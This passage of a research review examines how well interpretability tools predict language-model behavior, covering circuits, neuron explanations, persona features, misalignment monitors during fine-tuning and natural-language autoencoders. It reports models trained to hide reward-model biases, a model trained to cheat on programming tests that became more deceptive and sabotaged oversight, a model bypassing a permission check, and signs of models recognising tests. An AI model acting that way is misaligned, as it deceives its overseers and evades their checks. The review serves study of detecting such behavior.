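Unneeded connections may cause part of the instability. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with the problem by keeping only the stable parts. They run a search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it almost always appears. If each example is left out with probability p and a component must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, it is guaranteed to stay in the circuit after any

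r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

examples are added, removed or replaced. With their usual settings for image networks (p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95), r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. With more examples, they reached guarantees for up to 59 changes.

On standard IOI prompts, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections, compared with 30% for an ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both were 100% accurate. In image networks, the circuits found using altered sets of photographs also tended to be more similar to each other with certification than without it.

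A stable circuit can still be a poor predictor of the network. Anani and colleagues score each image circuit by its accuracy on photographs of its own class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as better generalization, but the circuits fail as forecasts of what the network will do, because they are wrong on only 6% of the photographs and so can reproduce at most about 7% of the network's errors.

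### Written explanations of neurons

A circuit can be tested by running it, but a written explanation of a neuron, such as "active on references to years", must first be turned into a testable claim. Jing Huang and colleagues did this for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The explanations came from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described each neuron after reading text that activated it. OpenAI had rated each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then comparing the predictions with the real activations.

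Huang and colleagues used a stricter standard, reading each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. In a hypothetical example, 100 sentences mention a year, and the "years" neuron is active on 50 of them and on 30 sentences that don't mention one. Someone who used the explanation to predict when the neuron is active would miss 30 of its 80 activations and wrongly expect it to be active on 50 other sentences.

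"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" tested whether GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL predicted when each neuron activates and what happens when its activation is changed. If a neuron represents years, for example, changing its activation should change how the model handles years. Even the explanations rated most confidently had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the behavior the explanations implied.

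Despite the high error rates, the explanations may still be accurate when the neurons are strongly active. GPT-4 wrote them from text that strongly activated the neurons, and a description can fit that text well but fail at lower activations, as the label "Golden Gate Bridge" did for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Sorting the errors by activation strength would help test this. If the errors disappear when the neuron is strongly active, the explanation is narrow but still useful for predicting what strong activations mean. If they persist, the explanation is false. Even for strong activations, the causal claim holds only if changing the neuron has the expected effect.

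## Forecasts for unseen inputs and for fine-tuned models

The "@@" test applied a mechanism to one new kind of input. Other studies have tried to forecast behavior more systematically. Some measure a network's internals on familiar inputs and forecast its answers on unfamiliar ones. Others measure training data and forecast what a model will do after training on it.

### Which rule a network has learned

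The 270 small transformers trained by Li and colleagues suit this kind of forecast because their training data fit two different rules. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. Every training string was valid under both rules, like "(())", or under neither, like "((((". The researchers tested every model on 1,000 strings that, like ")(", are valid only under the counting rule.

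To forecast the results, Li and colleagues looked at where attention heads attend from the end of a familiar string. Some heads separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions by attending more to one group than the other. A model that only counts doesn't need this information. They call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head.

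They also tested forecasts on models left out of the fitting. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out models | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
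| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random held-out models, predictions from the training settings alone would have been more accurate than predictions from the models' internals. Some of the heads' success may come from the same information, since one-layer models never learned the nesting rule and never had hierarchical heads. The models compared in the last column share the same depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the settings could hardly be used to distinguish them. The 0.73 is therefore the better estimate of how much the heads add to the settings' predictive value. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the heads and don't require recognizing a nesting pattern.

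Hierarchical heads come in two main types. *Violation-detecting* heads always favor positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. *Sign-matching* heads favor whichever group the last token belongs to. Both types are associated with the nesting rule, but when Li and colleagues ablated attention by making all attention patterns uniform, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less and models with sign-matching heads followed it more.

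That contrast appears only when the heads are sorted by their behavior on the new strings. For the forecast, the researchers sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, and under that sorting, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The difference may arise because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the new ones. So a pattern can be associated with a rule and still work against it, but this is less clear for the pattern the researchers used in the forecast.

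The effect of ablation on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effect on new ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who saw almost no effect on familiar strings could easily have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter.

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn from such examples to move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing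 dance?"

Heads that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted the second rule with an AUROC of 0.76, but the practical gain is small. The published precision and recall imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed this rule. Always guessing it would therefore be right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for guessing it only for models with such a head. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

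### Whether a known mechanism produced the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, forecast whether a language model's answers are correct on five tasks, mainly using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each task, they started from an account of an intermediate value the model computes. If the task is to output the name that isn't repeated, for example, the value is whether that name came first or second. They then searched for a part of the activations that carries this value, meaning that swapping that part between prompts changes the answer accordingly.

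Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether this part still does its job on a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the relevant part of its activations. Suppose it answers with the first name.
2. Insert that part into a run on another prompt, one that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the first name there too.
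4. Repeat this with several prompts, and use the share of matching answers as the score.

If the usual mechanism produced the original answer, the inserted activations should lead to the matching answer on the other prompts. If they often don't, the model probably reached the original answer some other way, and the method rates that answer as more likely to be wrong.

*Value probing* is cheaper. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the intermediate value from the same part of the activations, and the score is the highest probability it gives to any value:

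score = max P(value)

If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.98. An even split between "first" and "second" gives a score of 0.5, which suggests that the model hasn't computed the value clearly.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. They fitted everything on familiar prompts and then changed the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for one change per task, using the best version of the confidence score:

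| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Which name isn't repeated? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, with a distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
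| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed conditions, though its lead in the last row is within the noise. On familiar prompts, the last-token probe did slightly better on three of the five tasks.

Simulation's advantage over confidence in predicting errors depends on how much the change disrupts the model. In the city task, the researchers put two example cities from a single country in the prompt. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence predicted errors as well as simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence's prediction score fell to 0.739, while simulation's was 0.931.

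Simulation can only score an answer the model has already given, so it can check answers but can't forecast them. Some tasks also have a simpler check. A short program can find the name that isn't repeated and compare it with the model's answer, so the 0.997 is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a forecast. Simulation would be most valuable on tasks where the right answer is hard to work out, but researchers usually know less about the mechanism in those cases. On multiple-choice questions, the known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option, and simulation did slightly worse than confidence on familiar prompts.

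A causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast. Li and colleagues found that attention patterns could predict which rule a network had learned even when ablating them had no effect or the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the best predictors of whether one model's answers are right. But they also found that some representations in early layers had strong causal effects and predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The two sets of findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues didn't test whether a causal feature would have predicted the rule better.

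### Forecasts from training data

Some forecasts are about how a model will behave after fine-tuning. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that represent traits such as sycophancy. They used these vectors to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and computes the difference between the mean activations with and without that trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

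To screen a dataset, researchers can run the model on it before fine-tuning and measure how far the activations extend along the vector. Fine-tuning on data that scores high for sycophancy should make the model more sycophantic.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this kind of screening on two sets of training texts that implant the same false facts in different ways. It used eight persona vectors, each of which could perfectly distinguish examples of its own trait. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two sets on every fact, and the paper calls that trait the hardest to interpret as a clean sign of misalignment. The screening also covers only traits that researchers choose in advance, so it can't flag problems they didn't anticipate.

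Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast behavior without choosing a trait vector. They averaged the untrained model's activations over a dataset, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and treated the answers as a forecast. They tried this on datasets that look harmless but shift a model's preferences, such as its favorite animal. These are the rates at which Qwen3 14B named each target:

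| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third got the direction right but missed almost all of the change, and the fourth was completely wrong. A keyword search of the data and a review of it by GPT-4o detected none of the biases, so the method found something that these simpler checks missed.

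These predictions weren't made entirely in advance, however, because the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. On safety, the method also did little better than predicting no change. Across four other datasets, training raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to between 41.85% and 47.85%. The forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

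### A feature that rises before the test score does

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find which features became most active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then steered with the top 1,000. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in misaligned models.

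The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That isn't an independent test, because the researchers had found the feature by looking at which features rose in many of the same misaligned models.

The feature can also serve as a warning sign of misalignment. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. The feature's activity rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score on 44 test questions was still 0%. Misalignment appeared in the test at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

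Each mixture produced a separate model, though, so this experiment doesn't show the feature rising earlier in time. The reading at 5% is a useful warning for a developer who plans to add more of the same data, but it could be a false alarm for one who plans to release that model. A behavioral test might have given some warning too, because in the code mixtures, scores on a test for security flaws in the model's own code rose above their baseline before the measures of broader misalignment did.

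A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests is a better example. It also scored 0% on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. In further tests, the cheating model was more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. The feature's activity was thus a sign of a real problem that the main test had missed. However, the researchers ran the further tests because they suspected subtler effects, and they don't say the feature prompted that suspicion.

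In another case, some models fine-tuned on answers and code written by people gave answers that the grader counted as misaligned, but the feature was mostly inactive. These models had also become incoherent, and the researchers think the misalignment had a different cause. A monitor that relied on this feature would still have missed them.

The researchers give several reasons why their case was easy. They already knew which behavior to look for, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow enough for the relevant features to stand out. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the test questions, "toxic persona" came 58th. An auditor going down the list might have noticed it, but would still have had to realize that it mattered.

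The feature can also help screen data before training. Turning it up in the original model made the model better at predicting incorrect advice and worse at predicting nearly all the correct-advice datasets. Sorting whole datasets by this change gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers needed misaligned models to find the feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares them with random directions.

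Later work supports the feature's causal role. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training amplified similar features in four openly available models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and nearly restored normal behavior in misaligned ones.

### How much warning a monitor gives

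Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the timing directly. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they measured how far each model had moved along each direction d:

drift = (average activation now − average activation before training) · d

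A regression turned the seven drifts into an estimated rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6%. The researchers fitted it on four datasets and tested it on three others, with 468 checkpoints in all. For comparison, they built monitors from other signals:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
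| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. The SAE result may not apply to OpenAI's feature, because Nghiem and colleagues trained their own SAEs and didn't select a feature by steering.

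The seven-trait monitor was accurate but gave almost no advance notice. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, it detected misalignment before the behavioral test in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The short lead is unsurprising, since the researchers had fitted the monitor to each checkpoint's current misalignment. A monitor fitted to misalignment at later checkpoints might give more notice.

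The monitor could still save money by replacing most of the behavioral tests during training, but someone has to run many such tests to calibrate it. The calibration also doesn't always transfer. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the original monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint, and the recalibrated one missed 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

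### Forecasting from behavior alone

If a fine-tuned model already exists, its behavior in one area may be enough to forecast its behavior in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

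where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions should do so for 50% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate is 50%, the forecast for home repairs is 31%.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. When the researchers left one model out and forecast its rates from the others, the forecast typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. This method can't screen data before training, because it needs a fine-tuned model to test. But it doesn't use activations, so it is a baseline that any internal monitor meant to forecast how a trait will spread should beat.

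The spread of unsafe answers also depends on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on medical advice, the slope β for home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Training the later layers could therefore teach a model the unsafe medical answers with less spread to other subjects. Steering experiments would not have predicted this, because in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers and the slope did not fall with depth.

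## Comparisons with predictors that see only the text

Huang and colleagues predicted a model's errors better from its internals than from its confidence, but a careful reader of the text may also predict them better than confidence does. To test directly whether an interpretability tool improves on reading the text, researchers can have two predictors make the same forecast from the same text and give the tool to only one.

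Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, ran an early test of this kind on older explanation methods. They asked two small language models yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking, and had GPT-4 predict how likely each model was to answer yes. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with an explanation of each answer. The error of a forecast p, when the model's real probability of "yes" was y, was

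error = y · log(y/p) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − p))

A forecast of 60% when the real figure is 80% gives an error of about 0.09. These are the averages over all topics:

| Explanation shown to GPT-4 | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
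| Words the last layer attends to | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words that most affect the answer (integrated gradients) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The only improvement was 0.01, for one method in one model, and Mills and colleagues conclude that no method outperformed the control without explanations. GPT-4 predicted better when they gave it explanations known to be correct, so it could use good explanations. But none of the four methods identifies features or circuits, so this result doesn't show whether newer tools would help.

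### Finding out what changes a response

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested newer tools on behavior that nobody had planted. They built CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected responses and edits the prompt to learn what causes them. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE has four steps:

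1. *Sample.* The system collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Here, 26 of the 30 responses misstated the range.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. *Investigate.* Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behavior still occurs. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error to 1 response in 30.
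4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, in this case that names suggesting a range mislead Gemma.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and dropped the rest. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim counts as true. Showing the function without the surrounding script moved the rate from 87% to 93%, so a claim that the script matters would count as false. Using the names "upper" and "lower" lowered the rate to 57%, a change that falls between the two cutoffs, so that claim was dropped.

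The labels come from measured rates, so they stay correct even when Opus explained the behavior incorrectly. The main test set for Gemma had 682 true claims and 612 false ones.

### Three ways to read activations

The predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It received a transcript and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison conditions it could also use one tool up to five times:

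- An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about it.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a description of an activation without being asked anything specific. The predictor chooses up to 32 tokens per call.
- An SAE lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels.

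NLAs are the newest of these. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

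error = |h − rebuilt h|²

The NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The method needs no labeled examples, but it doesn't directly reward true statements, and NLAs often produce fabricated claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Statements were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over several tokens.

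### No gain over the transcript

None of the tools improved the forecasts. The table gives AUROCs on the Gemma claims for three different predictors:

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

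The tools did not improve accuracy. The published figures imply that Opus was right about 73% of the time with the transcript alone and 71 to 73% of the time with a tool. Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE than with the transcript alone.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to make the tools work. When they allowed 2, 5 or 10 calls per claim and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call, the AUROC for Opus changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The result was the same with Qwen3 8B as the target, and with all 4,433 Gemma claims instead of the 1,294 that passed their quality filters.

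On claims about responses with written reasoning, the transcript-only AUROC was 0.87, and again no tool raised it. Written reasoning can still obscure a cause. When Qwen3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, it included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced this to 4 of 30.

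A model has fuller access to its own activations than any of these tools, so the researchers also trained Qwen3 8B to judge such claims about itself. It improved greatly and roughly matched Opus 4.8. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behavior just as well, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. So the training seems to have taught both models what Qwen tends to do, without drawing on anything only Qwen could access. Belinda Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, in a narrower test where the possible cause was always a hint in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

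### Descriptions without causes

With the NLA, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four-fifths of these reversals were to "this edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The likely reason is that the tools described the contents of the prompt and the response but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA's descriptions for statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behavior, and found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, including those the predictor hadn't chosen, raised this only to 1.2%. A predictor that treats the lack of such a statement as evidence against a cause will therefore usually lean toward "no effect".

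Weaker hints were common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They were somewhat informative, but the transcript already contained that information. Adding the hints to the transcript-only forecast changed its AUROC by 0.001.

Two cases from earlier runs show how the gains and losses canceled. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether adding a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25. In the other case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which nobody had asked for, after copying the name from a default setting of an unrelated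 tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly lowered its probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

### Limits of the comparison

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because the labels come from interventions on the prompt, and a predictor that can intervene could approximate the experiment it is supposed to forecast. They also did not test any circuit-based methods. The null result therefore applies only to three ways of reading activations, and a predictor might still recover the missing causal link from weights or circuits. It is also unknown how well any predictor could do without running the experiment.

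Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. The way CHIVE finds causes probably favors a text-only predictor too. Every claim began as a hypothesis that Opus formed by reading text, so the test set is unlikely to include causes that no reader would think of, which are the ones where an internal tool would be most valuable.

Supporters of NLAs often recommend using them to suggest hypotheses rather than to choose between hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defense using four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a behavior. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. When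 two older Claude models received only a description of each behavior, their first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts for every case, and usually in every attempt. The sample is small, and one of the behaviors, planning a rhyme in advance, had been public knowledge since Lindsey and colleagues described it in 2025. Still, a language model's guesses are an easy baseline to obtain, and claims that a tool generated a new hypothesis should be compared with that baseline.

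### Finding what researchers have hidden

Similar tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which an investigator tries to uncover something that researchers trained a model to hide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned of 52 biases from an invented research paper. All reward models supposedly shared these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it established that the model understood its odd habits to be documented biases of reward models.

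With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, the investigator could win without seeing any training data. The NLA's output sometimes included the name of the invented study, which was not in the NLA's training text. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it may already have contained this knowledge. An SAE trained on similarly general text revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not what they had in common. It did not reliably raise the win rate.

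The advantage depended on the setup. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found. When the investigator could search the first-stage training text, it often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result to where the cause lies. Training a secret into a model can leave a concept active that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was two words in the prompt, which any reader could see. Success in an auditing game is therefore some evidence that a tool will reveal hidden content, but little that it can identify the real cause among several visible candidates.

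A model's unspoken belief that it is being tested would be a more natural example of hidden content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues predicted that signs of this belief in NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 would be more common in tests than in real use, and less common when they made the test prompts more realistic. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 tests the model never mentioned being tested. They also appeared in 2 of 50 real coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 tests where the researchers tried it. These results fit the predictions, but nobody can check what the model believed, and someone reading only the text could also have told many of the tests from real use.

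Newer NLAs may do better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let NLAs combine activations from several layers and tokens, and also reduced the NLAs' false statements. These changes improved results on audits that included judging whether a hint had misled a model, which is close to the causal question in CHIVE. They also found that every score improved early in training, but that long training could make an NLA worse at some of these audits.

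### Interpretability claims in system cards

Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about testing its models. One claim based on these tools is that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. Their results give little reason to trust the tools on such predictions about altered situations. They recommend treating causal claims from the tools as suggestive evidence and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added.

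They still consider the tools valuable because system cards often deal with more sophisticated behavior and with internal states that no other method can reveal. This is a reasonable motive for using them, but CHIVE provides no evidence that the tools are accurate in those cases.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it has moved toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading a model's text may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate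 real incidents, including what in the context drove a model to act.

If written reasoning becomes less informative, text-only predictors will probably get worse, which would make it easier for an internal tool to improve on their predictions. But most of the CHIVE transcripts contained no written reasoning, and the tools did not help on those either.
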